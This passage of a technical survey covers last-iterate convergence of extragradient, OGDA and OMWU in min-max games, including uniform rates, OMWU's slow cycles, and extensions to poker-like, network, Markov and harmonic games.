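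The last experiment tested a case outside the OMWU theorem, a five-by-five game with more than one equilibrium. The minimiser has one optimal strategy, which mixes the first three actions equally. The maximiser's optimal strategies form a triangle with corners at $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0, 0)$, $(0, 0, 0, \tfrac13, \tfrac23)$ and $(0, 0, 0, \tfrac23, \tfrac13)$. The distance to the equilibrium set fell at a linear rate under both methods. Wei and colleagues conjectured from this that the uniqueness assumption for OMWU can be relaxed.

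## Guarantees that hold for every game, 2020 to 2026

The linear rates of the previous section contain constants that depend on the payoff matrix, and for some games those constants are extremely poor. For example, the game $A_\delta$ has two actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, yet the guarantee for OGDA weakens as $\delta$ shrinks. A uniform rate holds for every game. It may depend only on the number of steps $T$, the number of actions and the size of the payoffs (in general problems, on the Lipschitz constant $L$ and the size of the strategy sets).

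The distance to $\mathcal{Z}^*$ has no uniform convergence rate, as extragradient's slow run on $A_\delta$ showed. Uniform rates therefore bound the duality gap and related error measures, although the proofs for extragradient and OGDA still start from the distance.

### What a shrinking distance guarantees

Adding up Korpelevich's inequality over the steps $t = 0, \dots, T$ bounds the total squared length of the trial steps. The sum telescopes: every distance except the first and the last appears on both sides and cancels. Without constraints, the trial step has length $\eta\|F(z_t)\|$, so taking $z^*$ to be the projection of $z_0$ gives

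$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\|F(z_t)\|^2 \le \frac{\mathrm{dist}(z_0, \mathcal{Z}^*)^2}{\eta^2(1 - \eta^2L^2)},$$

and for $\eta = 1/(\sqrt2 L)$ the right-hand side is $4L^2\,\mathrm{dist}(z_0, \mathcal{Z}^*)^2$. The smallest term is at most the average, so some iterate satisfies $\|F(z_t)\| \le 2L\,\mathrm{dist}(z_0, \mathcal{Z}^*)/\sqrt{T+1}$. If the players can move at most a length $D$ when they respond, the gap is at most $D\|F(z)\|$. The best iterate therefore has a gap of order $1/\sqrt T$ in every game. The same kind of sum gave the bound on OGDA's average gap in the previous section.

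The sum gives no such bound for the last iterate, because it would allow $\|F\|$ to be tiny for a million steps and then jump to $2L\,\mathrm{dist}(z_0, \mathcal{Z}^*)$. It allows only a few jumps of that size, but they could come at any step.

A bound on the best iterate also holds for the last iterate if the error measure never rises, because the last iterate is then the best one. The gap can rise. For $f = xy$ with both variables between $-1$ and $1$, the gap is $|x| + |y|$. Extragradient with $\eta = 0.1$, started at $(1, 0)$, raises the gap from $1$ to $1.36$ in eight steps, while the distance to the equilibrium $(0, 0)$ falls from $1$ to $0.96$.

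### The length of F

In two 2020 papers, Noah Golowich and colleagues obtained the first uniform last-iterate rates for extragradient and OGDA on general convex-concave problems. For unconstrained players, they bounded $\|F(z_T)\|$ by a constant times $1/\sqrt T$. They had to assume that both $F$ and its derivative are Lipschitz, which excludes many payoffs whose curvature changes abruptly.

Chavdarova, Jordan and Zampetakis (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Saddle-Point Optimizers via High-Resolution Differential Equations*, avoided the extra assumption by returning to continuous time. As the step size tends to zero, GDA, extragradient and OGDA all turn into the same equation, $\dot z = -F(z)$, which circles forever on $f = xy$. Chavdarova and colleagues therefore keep the terms of order $\eta$, which differ between the methods. For OGDA the result is

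$$\ddot z = -\tfrac{2}{\eta}\,\dot z - \tfrac{2}{\eta}\,F(z) - 2J(z)\,\dot z,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$. On $f = xy$ its solutions spiral inwards at the same speed as OGDA, to leading order in $\eta$. A Lyapunov function shows that they converge for every monotone Lipschitz $F$. Translated back into discrete steps, the argument gives a $1/\sqrt T$ rate for OGDA, but only for the best iterate.

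For extragradient, Eduard Gorbunov and colleagues had removed the assumption in 2021, still without constraints. The key fact is that $\|F(z_t)\|$ never rises. Write $a = F(z_t)$, $b = F(\bar z_t)$ and $c = F(z_{t+1})$ for the gradients at the current, trial and next points. The step from $z_t$ to $z_{t+1}$ is $-\eta b$, so monotonicity gives $\langle a - c, b\rangle \ge 0$. The points $z_{t+1}$ and $\bar z_t$ differ by $\eta(a - b)$, so the Lipschitz condition gives $\|c - b\| \le \eta L\|a - b\|$. Expanding the squares then yields

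$$\|a\|^2 - \|c\|^2 = \|a - b\|^2 - \|c - b\|^2 + 2\langle a - c, b \rangle \ge (1 - \eta^2L^2)\,\|a - b\|^2 \ge 0.$$

Together with the telescoped sum, this proves $\|F(z_T)\| \le 2L\,\mathrm{dist}(z_0, \mathcal{Z}^*)/\sqrt{T+1}$ for the last iterate, because the decrease in distance bounds the sum of the errors and the decrease in $\|F\|$ makes the last error the smallest.

### The tangent residual

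With constraints, $\|F\|$ is no longer a measure of error, because it need not vanish at an equilibrium. At the equilibrium of $A_{0.01}$ it is about $1.01$. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Finite-Time Last-Iterate Convergence for Learning in Multi-Player Games*, replace it with the tangent residual, which counts only the part of $-F(z)$ along which the players can move. Let $N(z)$ be the set of vectors that point straight out of $\mathcal{Z}$ at $z$, together with zero. Then

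$$r(z) = \min_{w \in N(z)} \|F(z) + w\|.$$

The quantity $r(z)$ is the available push from the previous section and the error $\mathrm{dist}(0, T(z))$ in the definition of metric subregularity. It is zero exactly at equilibria, and the gap is at most $D\,r(z)$. For $A_{0.01}$ at $x = (1, 0)$ and $y = (0, 1)$, the minimiser cannot improve and the maximiser gains slightly by using the first column, so $r = 0.01/\sqrt2 \approx 0.007$. The gap there is $0.01$, and the distance to the equilibrium set is $0.70$.

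Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng prove that $r(z_t)$ never rises under extragradient with $\eta < 1/L$. For OGDA with $\eta < 1/(2L)$, the quantity that never rises is

$$r(z_t)^2 + \|F(z_t) - F(z'_{t-1})\|^2,$$

where $z'_{t-1}$ is the previous trial point. The correction compares the same two points as the one in Popov's measure, by their gradients instead of their positions. Several more obvious candidates fail. The lengths of the trial step and of the full step can both rise even in bilinear games. So can the natural residual, which is the length of a projected gradient step and is easier to compute than $r$.

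A computer search found the OGDA measure. The claim that a quantity never rises can be written as the claim that a polynomial is never negative, given the algorithm's update rule and the properties of $F$. One way to prove this is to write the polynomial, plus multiples of the known inequalities, as a sum of squares, which a semidefinite programme can search for. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng also used the programme to search for the measure itself, among combinations of $r^2$ and the gradients at the two points, and then removed ingredients until a minimal set was left. Readers can check the resulting proofs by hand.

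The same two-part argument as before now gives a uniform rate with constraints. With $\eta = 1/(\sqrt2L)$,

$$r(z_T) \le \frac{6L\,\mathrm{dist}(z_0, \mathcal{Z}^*)}{\sqrt T}$$

for extragradient, and OGDA has the same rate with a larger constant. The theorem covers any closed convex strategy sets, including the parabola-shaped ones on which OGDA has no linear rate.

### A Lyapunov function without a known solution

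Upadhyaya, Latafat and Giselsson (2025), in *A Lyapunov analysis of Korpelevich's extragradient method with fast and flexible extensions*, found a Lyapunov function for extragradient that, unlike the distance, requires no knowledge of a solution. It uses only the three points the method computes in one step:

$$V_t = \frac{2}{\eta}\langle z_t - z_{t+1},\, F(z_t) - F(\bar z_t)\rangle + \frac{1}{\eta^2}\|z_{t+1} - \bar z_t\|^2 + \frac{1}{\eta^2}\|z_t - z_{t+1}\|^2.$$

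Without constraints, it equals $\|F(z_t)\|^2$. For $\eta < 1/L$ it is non-negative, and it vanishes only at an equilibrium. It also explains why the tangent residual falls, because $V_t$ always lies between two consecutive values of $r^2$:

$$r(z_t)^2 \ge V_t \ge r(z_{t+1})^2.$$

For the right-hand inequality, note that $z_{t+1}$ is the projection of $z_t - \eta F(\bar z_t)$. The vector $w = (z_t - z_{t+1})/\eta - F(\bar z_t)$ therefore belongs to $N(z_{t+1})$, so $r(z_{t+1}) \le \|F(z_{t+1}) + w\|$. Expand the square of the right-hand side. Monotonicity allows $F(z_t)$ to replace $F(z_{t+1})$ in the inner product, and the Lipschitz condition bounds $\|F(z_{t+1}) - F(\bar z_t)\|$ by $L\|z_{t+1} - \bar z_t\|$. The outcome is

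$$r(z_{t+1})^2 \le V_t - \frac{1 - \eta^2L^2}{\eta^2}\,\|z_{t+1} - \bar z_t\|^2.$$

For the left-hand inequality, let $q$ be the shortest vector of the form $F(z_t) + w$ with $w$ in $N(z_t)$, so that $\|q\| = r(z_t)$, and let $p = (z_t - \bar z_t)/\eta$. An outward vector at any of the three points makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the direction to either of the others. This gives one inequality at $z_t$ towards $\bar z_t$, one at $\bar z_t$ towards $z_{t+1}$, and one at $z_{t+1}$ towards $z_t$. Their sum is $V_t \le 2\langle q, p\rangle - \|p\|^2$, which is at most $\|q\|^2$.

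Upadhyaya and colleagues also show that the squared distance to any equilibrium falls by at least $\alpha V_t$ per step, where $\alpha = \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\big(\sqrt{5 - 4\eta^2L^2} - 1\big)$. The best step size for this bound is $\eta = \sqrt5/(3L)$, which gives $\alpha = 5/(27L^2)$. Telescoping then yields

$$r(z_{T+1})^2 \le V_T \le \frac{5.4\,L^2\,\mathrm{dist}(z_0, \mathcal{Z}^*)^2}{T+1},$$

which lowers the constant 6 in the bound on $r$ to about $2.3$. In a matrix game the gap of the last iterate is therefore at most about $9.3\,\|A\|/\sqrt{T}$.

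Since the method can compute $V_t$, it can also use $V_t$ to test other steps. Upadhyaya and colleagues let the user propose a direction, for example from an approximate Newton method. The algorithm combines this direction with the extragradient step, using a line search to choose weights that make $V_t$ decrease enough. Good directions can make convergence faster than linear near a solution. $V_t$ is specific to extragradient, since a counterexample shows that it can increase under Tseng's closely related method.

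### Why the rate is not better

For a fixed game the bound is pessimistic. A sequence that never rises and has a finite sum must shrink faster than $1/T$, because the terms between $T/2$ and $T$ add up to at least $T/2$ times the last one, and their sum tends to zero. So $T\,V_T$ tends to zero in every problem, and in matrix games the decay is eventually exponential. How soon the faster decay begins depends on the game.

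A family of bilinear payoffs without constraints shows that the uniform rate cannot improve for these methods. Let $f = x_1y_1 + \sigma x_2y_2$ with $0 < \sigma < 1$, so that $L = 1$, and start at distance 1 from the origin with $x_1 = y_1 = 0$. Each extragradient step multiplies the squared distance by $1 - \eta^2\sigma^2 + \eta^4\sigma^4$, and $\|F\|$ is $\sigma$ times the distance. If $\sigma = 1/(\eta\sqrt T)$, the distance after $T$ steps is still about $0.61$, so

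$$\|F(z_T)\| \approx \frac{0.61}{\eta\sqrt T}.$$

With $\eta = 1/\sqrt2$ this is $0.86/\sqrt T$, and the upper bound is about $2/\sqrt T$. With a larger $\sigma$ the players would have converged sooner, and with a smaller one the error would have been small from the start. Golowich and colleagues proved a lower bound of order $1/\sqrt T$ for a class of methods that repeat one fixed update, including extragradient and OGDA. The average iterate of both methods has a gap of order $1/T$, so the last iterate converges more slowly in the worst case.

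### A game on which OMWU stays slow

OMWU has no uniform last-iterate rate, even though its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. Cai, Kroer and colleagues proved this with the game $A_\delta$. For every small $\delta$, the gap of OMWU is still above a fixed constant at some step later than a constant times $1/(\eta\delta)$. Orabona has since proved that OMWU with a small constant step converges to an equilibrium in every matrix game.

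This rules out every uniform rate. If some function of $T$ bounded the gap in all two-by-two games and tended to zero, it would eventually stay below the fixed constant. But for small enough $\delta$, the bad step comes after that point, which contradicts the bound.

The table shows OMWU on $A_{0.01}$ from a uniform start with $\eta = 0.1$. The figures are approximate. At equilibrium, the second row has probability $0.0099$ and the first column has probability $0.495$.

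| Step | Probability of second row | Probability of first column | Duality gap | Distance to $\mathcal{Z}^*$ | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 130 | 0.0099 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 2,600 | $10^{-30}$ | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.62 |
| 5,100 | 0.0099 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

At first the minimiser plays the second row too often, so the second column is better for the maximiser, who moves towards it. This makes the first row better for the minimiser. After about 130 steps the minimiser's strategy matches its equilibrium strategy, but by then the maximiser rarely plays the first column.

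From then on the first column is better for the maximiser, but by at most $\delta$. The log-odds of the first column can grow by only $\eta\delta = 0.001$ per step, so the return to $0.495$ takes about 2,500 steps. Throughout, the first row is better for the minimiser. OMWU adds that advantage to the minimiser's log-odds for that row at every step, and the probability of the second row falls to about $10^{-30}$.

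At step 2,600 the players are only $0.014$ from the equilibrium, but the minimiser needs about as long to undo the accumulated advantage as it took to build up. Until then the minimiser plays the second row too rarely, so the first column stays slightly better for the maximiser and its probability climbs to $0.92$. At that point the minimiser could gain $0.42$ by switching to the second row. The players then return close to their starting point and begin a slightly smaller loop.

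The KL divergence hardly changes during the loop, although the gap rises greatly. The divergence is the sum of one term for each player. At step 2,600 the maximiser's term is zero and the minimiser's is $0.62$, because the minimiser has almost stopped playing a row with equilibrium probability $0.0099$. At step 5,100 the minimiser's term is zero and the maximiser's is $0.62$. The gap is very different at these two steps. At step 2,600 the maximiser is playing its equilibrium strategy, so the minimiser would gain almost nothing from the missing row, and its absence does not raise the gap.

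The gap can therefore rise even when the potential never does. The potential only guarantees that the gap stays below a bound proportional to the square root of the divergence, and at $0.62$ that bound is too weak to rule out a gap of $0.42$.

### Forgetfulness

Cai, Kroer and colleagues prove the same slow convergence for a wider family of methods, optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader (OFTRL), so the exponential weights are not the cause. At each step, these methods choose the strategy that maximises the sum of its past payoffs, counting the latest twice, minus a penalty for extreme strategies. OMWU uses entropy as the penalty. The theorem also covers the logarithmic penalty, the Tsallis family of entropies, and the squared Euclidean norm.

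The last case is the closest comparison with OGDA, which uses the same norm. When a gradient step would take the minimiser beyond $x = (1, 0)$, OGDA projects back to $(1, 0)$ and starts the next step from there, discarding the excess. OFTRL also projects, but it keeps the full sum of payoffs and projects that sum afresh each time. After 2,500 steps in the corner, OGDA's minimiser can leave as soon as the second row becomes better, but OFTRL's can leave only once the sum has come back down. Cai, Kroer and colleagues call methods like OGDA forgetful.

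This may also explain why poker researchers have long found regret matching⁺ much faster in practice than regret matching, although the two have similar regret guarantees. Regret matching keeps a running total of each action's regret, even when the total is very negative, whereas regret matching⁺ resets negative totals to zero. Regret matching corresponds to a follow-the-regularised-leader method, and regret matching⁺ to projected gradient steps.

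Cai, Kroer and colleagues extend the example to games with $2n$ actions per player by copying each action $n$ times. They conjecture that varying the step size would not help, and in their experiments an adaptive step size produced the same loops. Outside zero-sum games, *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) similarly finds such methods exponentially slower than mirror descent, the family that includes OGDA.

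*Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* points out that the concept still lacks a formal definition. FLBR-MWU, a look-ahead relative of OMWU, also uses exponential weights, yet it converged faster than OGDA on the same two-by-two game. So exponential weights alone do not prevent fast convergence on $A_\delta$.

### Best, random and last iterates

Even when the last iterate is bad, most iterates, or at least one, may be good. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025) distinguish these cases in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*. The random iterate is $z_t$ for a step $t$ drawn uniformly from $1, \dots, T$. Its expected gap is the average of the $T$ gaps, which is not the same as the gap of the average strategy. Researchers usually prove a best-iterate rate by bounding the random iterate. For OGDA, the best, random and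 last iterates all have a uniform rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

The random iterate of OMWU is also slow. In the run above, the gap exceeds $0.1$ in about 2,100 of the first 5,100 steps. Cai, Farina and colleagues prove that, for small $\delta$, a block of about $1/\delta$ steps with a constant gap begins within about $\tfrac1\delta\ln\tfrac1\delta$ steps. The average gap at the end of the block is therefore at least of order $1/\ln(1/\delta)$. So for any $T$, some two-by-two game has an average gap at least of order $1/\ln T$ after $T$ steps. With the squared Euclidean norm in place of entropy as the regulariser, the average gap need not fall at all.

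The best iterate is much better, because the gap in the table is already $0.004$ at step 130. For two-by-two games with a fully mixed equilibrium, Cai, Farina and colleagues prove that OMWU's best iterate has a gap of order $T^{-1/6}$. The proof handles the first steps of play separately. Let $\delta$ now be the smallest probability in the equilibrium.

In the opening phase, the players' smallest gap so far shrinks almost like $1/t$, whatever the value of $\delta$, until it is at most $2\delta$.

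For the rest of the run, the proof bounds the average gap and allows the bound to depend on $\delta$. It divides the $T$ steps into blocks of length $B$. Within a block, the KL potential limits the two players' total regret against any fixed strategies to order $1/\delta$. The players' best responses may change during the block, and the cost of this depends on how far the strategies move. Here the telescoping argument returns, now with KL in place of the squared distance. It bounds the total squared movement by a constant, so the total movement is at most of order $\sqrt T$. The sum of all gaps is then at most of order

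$$\frac{T}{B}\cdot\frac1\delta + B\sqrt T.$$

With $B = T^{1/4}\delta^{-1/2}$ both terms equal $T^{3/4}\delta^{-1/2}$, so the average gap is of order $T^{-1/4}\delta^{-1/2}$. The gap of the best iterate is at most the smaller of $\delta$ and this average, up to constants. In the worst case the two are equal, which happens at $\delta = T^{-1/6}$ and gives a rate of $T^{-1/6}$. The bound on the average holds for any number of actions, but the analysis of the opening phase works only for two-by-two games.

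### Energy dissipation

Lazarsfeld and colleagues improved the best-iterate rate in 2026 and gave a geometric account of the slow stretches. They follow the accumulated payoffs instead of the strategies. Let $u_i$ be the accumulated payoff of the minimiser's action $i$, counted so that higher is better for the minimiser, and $v_j$ that of the maximiser's action $j$, both multiplied by the step size. The energy is

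$$E(u, v) = \ln\sum_i e^{u_i} + \ln\sum_j e^{v_j}.$$

The gradient of $E$ consists of the two current strategies, $x$ and $y$. In continuous time, $u$ changes at rate $-Ay$ and $v$ at rate $A^\top x$, so the energy changes at rate $-x^\top Ay + y^\top A^\top x = 0$. The accumulated payoffs therefore move along a level set of the energy. When the equilibrium is fully mixed, the energy differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, so this is the conservation law behind the cycles of MWU.

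A discrete MWU step follows the tangent of the level set and ends outside it, because $E$ is convex. OMWU's correction turns the step inwards, and the energy falls. The outward drift and the inward correction are both proportional to the curvature of $E$ in the direction of motion, which equals the sum $V$ of the variances of the two players' payoffs. When one accumulated payoff is much larger than the others, the logarithm of the sum of exponentials nearly equals that payoff. The energy is then nearly linear, so the correction has almost no effect.

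On $A_{0.01}$ at step 2,600, the minimiser's payoff variance is about $10^{-30}$, and the maximiser's is about $0.000025$ because the columns differ by only $\delta$. Each step lowers the divergence by roughly $\eta^2V/2$, or $10^{-7}$. At that rate, removing the remaining $0.62$ would take about five million steps. Almost all progress happens in the short part of each loop when both players mix their actions.

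Tracking the energy precisely also improves the uniform bounds. For two-by-two games with a fully mixed equilibrium and a uniform start, the gap of the best iterate is at most of order $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$, close to OGDA's rate. Lazarsfeld and colleagues conjecture the same for larger games.

No such result is possible for the distance. For every $T$ there is a two-by-two game in which the first $T$ iterates from a uniform start are all at least $1/3$ from the equilibrium in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, added over both players). The KL divergence also stays above $1/9$ throughout. The second row of the table is a similar case, with a gap of $0.004$ at a distance of $0.59$. The uniform start matters too, because from some other starting points even the best gap has no rate that holds for every game.

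### Playing the average

The gap of OMWU's average strategies is of order $\ln d/T$ uniformly over games, where $d$ is the number of actions per player. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, found a way to make the players play these averages.

Each player runs OMWU in the background and plays the mean of all the strategies it has produced so far. The difficulty is that OMWU needs the payoffs against the opponent's background strategy $\hat y_t$, whereas the player observes the payoffs $A\bar y_t$ against the mean. But payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, so

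$$A\hat y_t = t\,A\bar y_t - (t - 1)\,A\bar y_{t-1}.$$

Each player can compute the right-hand side from the last two observations. The background run is then identical to ordinary OMWU, including its loops, and the players use the averages of that run as their strategies. The last iterate therefore has a gap of order $\ln d/T$ at every step $T$, and the players don't need to know in advance when they will stop.

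Methods that pull each iterate back towards the starting point, like the Halpern iteration in recent linear programming solvers, had already achieved a $1/T$ rate for the last iterate, but their constants grow polynomially with $d$. The averaging method needs linear payoffs, so it does not extend to all convex-concave problems. Its dependence on $T$ is the best possible for methods that use only gradients.

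## Multi-agent learning, 2021 to 2026

The linear rates for matrix games depend on the operator $F$ being monotone and on the distance to the equilibrium set being at most a constant times the gap. Poker, games on networks and games that move between states have neither property in their most obvious formulations. Much of the work since 2021 reformulates these games so that the distance argument applies. Payoffs that are noisy or change during learning add a further difficulty, because the distance can then increase.

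### Sequential games with hidden information

A poker player makes several decisions in a hand without seeing the opponent's cards. Listing the action probabilities at each decision point is the obvious way to describe a strategy, but it makes the payoff not convex-concave, because the chance of reaching an outcome contains a product of the player's own probabilities.

The sequence form, which Bernhard von Stengel introduced in 1996, removes these products by recording the probability of each whole sequence of a player's own choices. Suppose a player first checks or bets and, if the opponent bets after a check, folds or calls. The strategy is a vector with

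$$x_{\text{check}} + x_{\text{bet}} = 1, \qquad x_{\text{check, fold}} + x_{\text{check, call}} = x_{\text{check}},$$

and no negative entries. These are linear constraints, so the strategy set is a polytope, called a treeplex. The probability of an outcome is one entry of $x$ times one entry of $y$ times the probability of the cards, so the expected payoff is $x^\top G y$ for a fixed matrix $G$. This works if players never forget their own earlier choices. The sequence form is also compact. A player with ten independent two-way decisions has 1,024 complete plans but only 20 sequence probabilities.

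Hidden-information games are bilinear games on polytopes. Their equilibrium set is a convex product $\mathcal{X}^* \times \mathcal{Y}^*$, and the 2020 theorem on OGDA already covers these games. Lee, Kroer and Luo (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games*, point out that OGDA therefore converges linearly in squared distance, however many equilibria there are. But each OGDA step requires a projection onto the whole treeplex, which takes on the order of $P^2 \log P$ operations for $P$ sequence probabilities.

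Their main subject is a cheaper kind of update. A dilated regulariser applies entropy, or the squared norm, to the action probabilities at each decision point $h$ and multiplies the result by the probability that the player's own choices lead there. The update then splits into small updates, one per decision point. The algorithm works backwards from the last decisions and passes the value of each one to the decision before it. With entropy, the matching Bregman divergence from an equilibrium $z^*$ works out as

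$$D(z^*, z) = \sum_h \alpha_h\, z^*_{\sigma(h)}\, \mathrm{KL}(q^*_h, q_h),$$

where $q_h$ contains the action probabilities at $h$, $z^*_{\sigma(h)}$ is the probability that the player's own equilibrium choices lead to $h$, and $\alpha_h$ is a fixed weight. Mistakes at decision points that the equilibrium strategy never reaches therefore cost nothing.

Euclidean distance in the sequence form also gives little weight to decisions a player rarely reaches. If a player checks 1% of the time, the strategies of always calling after a check and calling half the time are only $0.007$ apart, although their action distributions at that decision are $0.71$ apart.

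Lee and colleagues measure progress by the smallest divergence between the iterate and any equilibrium. They show that OGDA, OMWU and the dilated versions of both converge in the last iterate, and that dilated OMWU converges linearly if the equilibrium is unique. Even Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, has more than one equilibrium, because the first player has a continuum of optimal strategies.

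### Networks of zero-sum games

Games with more than two players usually can't be written as min-max problems. An exception is a network in which each player plays a two-player game with each neighbour, using the same strategy against all of them, and the payoffs of all players always sum to zero. The motivating example in *Fast Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Ascent in Network Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games* (Piliouras, Sim and colleagues, 2022) is an online poker site where each user plays several others one-on-one.

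These games still differ from two-player ones, because a player's payoff can vary between equilibria. Suppose Ann must give one coin to either Bob or Carol. She loses a coin either way, so every way of randomising between them is an equilibrium, but some equilibria favour Bob and others Carol.

The proof collects all players' sequence-form strategies in one vector $x$, in a polytope $\mathcal{X}$. The matrix $R$ contains the payoffs of every pairwise game with a minus sign. Let an imaginary player choose $x$ to minimise $x^\top R y$ while a second one chooses $y$ to minimise $y^\top R x$. If both start at the same point, they make identical moves, and these moves are exactly those of the original players running OGDA. The zero-sum property of the network becomes

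$$x^\top R y + y^\top R x = 0 \quad \text{for all } x, y \in \mathcal{X}.$$

Setting $y = x$ gives $x^\top R x = 0$, so $x^*$ is an equilibrium of the network exactly when $x^\top R x^* \ge 0$ for all $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$. These conditions are linear in $x^*$, so the equilibrium set $\mathcal{X}^*$ is convex. The operator $F(x) = Rx$ is also monotone, since expanding $(x - y)^\top R (x - y)$ and applying the identity gives zero.

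With both properties restored, the matrix-game proof carries over and gives

$$\mathrm{dist}(x_t, \mathcal{X}^*)^2 \le 64\,(1 + c)^{-t}\, \mathrm{dist}(x_1, \mathcal{X}^*)^2,$$

where $c > 0$ depends on the game. No uniqueness is necessary. In simulations, Piliouras and colleagues plotted this distance for random networks of three and four players and for five players of Kuhn poker. It fell exponentially in each, but convergence took much longer as the number of players grew.

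### Markov games

A Markov game moves between states. In each state $s$ the players choose actions, which together with $s$ determine how much the maximiser gains from the minimiser and the probability distribution of the next state. Payoffs are discounted by a factor $\gamma < 1$ per round. A policy gives one mixed strategy for each state.

The players' values are not convex-concave in their policies. Suppose a player must choose the right door in two successive states to win. Averaging a policy that always chooses the right door with one that never does, state by state, gives a policy that wins with probability one quarter, although the average of the two policies' winning probabilities is one half. The guarantee for average iterates therefore no longer holds, and last iterates matter even more than in matrix games.

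The set of equilibrium policies is nevertheless simple, because it is a product over the states. Let $V^*_s$ be the value of the game from state $s$. In state $s$ the players face a matrix game $Q^*_s$, whose entries are the immediate payment plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of $V^*$ at the next state. Let $\mathcal{Z}^*_s = \mathcal{X}^*_s \times \mathcal{Y}^*_s$ be the set of strategy pairs that equilibrium policies use in state $s$. Any combination of such pairs, one from each state, is again an equilibrium, so the squared distance to the equilibrium set is the sum over states of the squared distances to the sets $\mathcal{Z}^*_s$.

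Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent*, run OGDA separately in every state. The players don't know $Q^*_s$ in advance, and the matrix in each state depends on how they currently act in the others. The method therefore adds a critic, a running estimate of each state's value that changes ever more slowly. In round $t$ the players in state $s$ use the matrix $Q^t_s$ computed from the critic.

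The effect on the distance is easy to see. For an equilibrium $z^*$ of $Q^*_s$, the term that a fixed matrix game makes non-negative now satisfies only

$$\langle F_t(z'_t), z'_t - z^* \rangle \ge -2 \max_{i,j} |Q^t_s(i,j) - Q^*_s(i,j)|.$$

The squared distance can therefore rise by an amount proportional to $\eta$ times the critic's error, and the proof has to show that these errors fade fast enough. The outcome is

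$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_s \mathrm{dist}(z^T_s, \mathcal{Z}^*_s)^2 = O\!\left(\frac{|S|^2}{\theta^4\, T} + \frac{\eta\,\varepsilon}{\theta^2 (1-\gamma)}\right), \qquad \theta = \eta\, C\, (1-\gamma).$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $\varepsilon$ bounds the error in the players' gradient and value estimates, and $C$ is the constant in the error bound $\mathrm{Gap} \ge C\,\mathrm{dist}$ for the matrices $Q^*_s$. With exact feedback, the distance falls like $1/\sqrt T$, much slower than the exponential rate for a single matrix game.

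The theorem only allows step sizes up to $10^{-4}\sqrt{(1-\gamma)^5/|S|}$, which is $10^{-7}$ for ten states and $\gamma = 0.9$. The factor in front of $1/T$ is then of order $10^{34}/C^4$. Like the bounds for OMWU, the theorem shows that the distance converges but does not predict how long this takes. An advantage of the method is that each player needs only their own payoff information, not the opponent's actions. A player who uses it also converges to a best response if the opponent plays a fixed policy.

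### Harmonic games

A harmonic game can have any number of players, and its payoffs need not sum to a constant. A game is harmonic if, for some positive weights on the players' actions, the weighted gains and losses from all unilateral changes of action sum to zero at every combination of actions. In matching pennies, equal weights work because the loser would gain 2 by switching and the winner would lose 2. If Even's stakes are tripled, the game is no longer zero-sum, but it remains harmonic with three times the weight on Odd's actions. Every two-player zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium is harmonic.

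The tripled game shows why the distance to equilibrium should be weighted. Let $a$ and $b$ be the deviations of Odd's and Even's probabilities from $1/2$. Gradient play gives $\dot a = -4b$ and $\dot b = 12a$, so the players move around an ellipse. Starting from $(0.1, 0)$, they pass through about $(0, 0.17)$ and later return to where they started. Their ordinary distance from the equilibrium rises and falls along the way, while the weighted quantity $3a^2 + b^2$ stays constant.

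In general, write $G_i(w)$ for the vector of expected losses of player $i$'s actions when everyone plays $w$. A game is harmonic exactly when there are weights $m_i > 0$ and a fully mixed point $w^*$ with

$$\sum_i m_i \langle G_i(w), w_i - w^*_i \rangle = 0 \quad \text{for every } w.$$

A centre of the game is any point that satisfies this condition, fully mixed or not. Every centre is an equilibrium, but the converse is false. The set of centres is convex because the condition is linear in $w^*$. The full equilibrium set can be non-convex, so the projection onto it need not be unique.

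Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, prove that OMWU, its extragradient version and their relatives with several other regularisers converge linearly to a centre $w_\infty$:

$$D(w_\infty, w_{t+1}) \le 2\kappa\, e^{-\gamma \eta^2 t}\, D(w_\infty, w_0).$$

Here $D$ is the Bregman divergence of the regulariser, $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest weight $m_i$, and $\gamma > 0$ (no longer a discount factor) depends on the game and on the starting point. The theorem requires a small step size and a regularity condition that always holds if the players interact only in pairs. It does not require a unique equilibrium.

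The proof also shows that the limit $w_\infty$ is the centre that was nearest at the start, in weighted divergence. Because the displayed condition is an equality, each step changes the weighted divergence from every centre by the same amount, so the difference between the divergences from any two centres stays constant. The divergence from $w_\infty$ ends at zero and no other can end lower, so none can have started lower. For the versions without optimism, Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that when interactions are pairwise, the divergence from any fully mixed equilibrium instead grows at least geometrically until the players leave any given region around it.

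### Noise and the limits of a small step

So far the players have known their exact gradients, apart from the error $\varepsilon$ in Markov games. Now add to each gradient a random error with mean zero and expected squared length $\sigma^2$. An unlucky error can push the players away from every equilibrium, so the distance can fall only in expectation. Even that fails near the equilibrium. For extragradient on $f = xy$, the expected squared distance $d_t^2$ obeys

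$$d_{t+1}^2 = (1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4)\, d_t^2 + (\eta^2 + \eta^4)\,\sigma^2 .$$

The expected squared distance to the equilibrium settles at $\sigma^2(1 + \eta^2)/(1 - \eta^2)$, slightly above $\sigma^2$. A smaller constant step does not bring it below $\sigma^2$, because the progress per step and the error added by noise both shrink roughly in proportion to $\eta^2$.

A strongly convex penalty changes this balance. Choose an anchor $\rho = (\rho_x, \rho_y)$ and let the players solve

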